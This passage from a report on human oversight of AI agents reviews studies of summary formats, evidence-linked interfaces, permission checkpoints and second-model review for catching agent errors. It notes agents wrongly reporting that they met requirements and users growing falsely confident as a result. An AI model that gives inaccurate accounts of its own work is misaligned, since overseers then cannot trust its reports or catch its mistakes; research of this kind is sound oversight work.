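Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a summary could direct people to the right questions. Twelve people, eight of them from the pizza and aquarium sessions, reviewed finished runs and decided whether the results were correct. They used three kinds of summary, each with links to screenshots, and could always open the full log.

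The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions. The second was a short written justification whose phrases linked to the evidence. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick for each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium, the agent might assume that the family doesn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price.

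| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Justification with linked evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 min |

The order makes sense, because a flowchart can look reasonable even when the agent has carried out one of its steps badly. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process seemed logical. Fluent reasoning traces cause the same problem. But each summary was tested on its own three tasks, so the differences may reflect how hard the tasks were. With so few judgements, even the gap between the flowchart and the list of requirements could be due to chance.

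On average, participants ranked the full log last for general use. But when the researchers asked eight of them which format would best help them check a result, the full log came first because of its detail. They seem to have wanted a short overview, with the full log available for checking.

The researchers then built an interface like that and tested it on 12 new people, using runs by GPT-5. It showed the full log and screenshots beside a list of requirements and assumptions, and clicking on an item highlighted its evidence in the log. The comparison version showed only the log and screenshots. Each person reviewed four results with each version, two of them wrong, and could use the web freely. The counts in the table are derived from the percentages and average ratings in the paper.

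| | Log only | Log with requirements, assumptions and linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they accepted two more correct results. They rejected wrong results about 40 seconds faster, but this could be due to chance. There is slightly better evidence that people who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new interface, which is more worrying. As in the 233-person fact-checking experiment, a more structured way to check answers did not make people better at checking them.

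The ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Software that generated the lists would probably make the same mistake unless something independent of the agent checked each requirement. However, many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit for people who wouldn't do that at home.

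Linked evidence also can't show what the agent failed to look for. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent's search was complete. A list of assumptions can help by reminding people that there were other options, but two people worried that a short list meant the software had left some assumptions out.

### Checkpoints

A log or summary can reveal a harmful action after the agent has taken it, while a request for permission can prevent it. People in the Magentic-UI sessions accepted being asked before payments and emails. Six of the 12 thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a basket, and three found it excessive to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Feng and colleagues warn that people may stop paying attention if their only job is to approve one step after another. Four participants wanted to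 suggest alternatives instead of just accepting or refusing.

At a checkpoint, the agent also has to wait for the user. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code in which the agent waited about 60 seconds for an answer to its question, then carried on without one (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*). The time limit keeps a long run from stalling over a trivial choice, but people who do something else while the agent works, as most of the Magentic-UI participants wanted to, would often miss the question.

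Software can also check the work before the user sees it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a second model reviewed the files that small agents had produced and gave the agents feedback on what was missing. For one agent, the share of runs that produced all 15 required files rose from 44% to 78%. The test measured only whether the files existed, so someone would still have to check their contents.

A request for permission would be more useful if it came with evidence. Before sending the first of the 100 emails, the agent could show the shop assistant the delivery date and the calculator's settings, and she might notice "United States" in time to stop the emails. None of these studies measured how many errors people catch when they are shown such evidence. This check would work best for a mistake that affects every order. If the agent misread a single order, the email about it would probably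 still go out.
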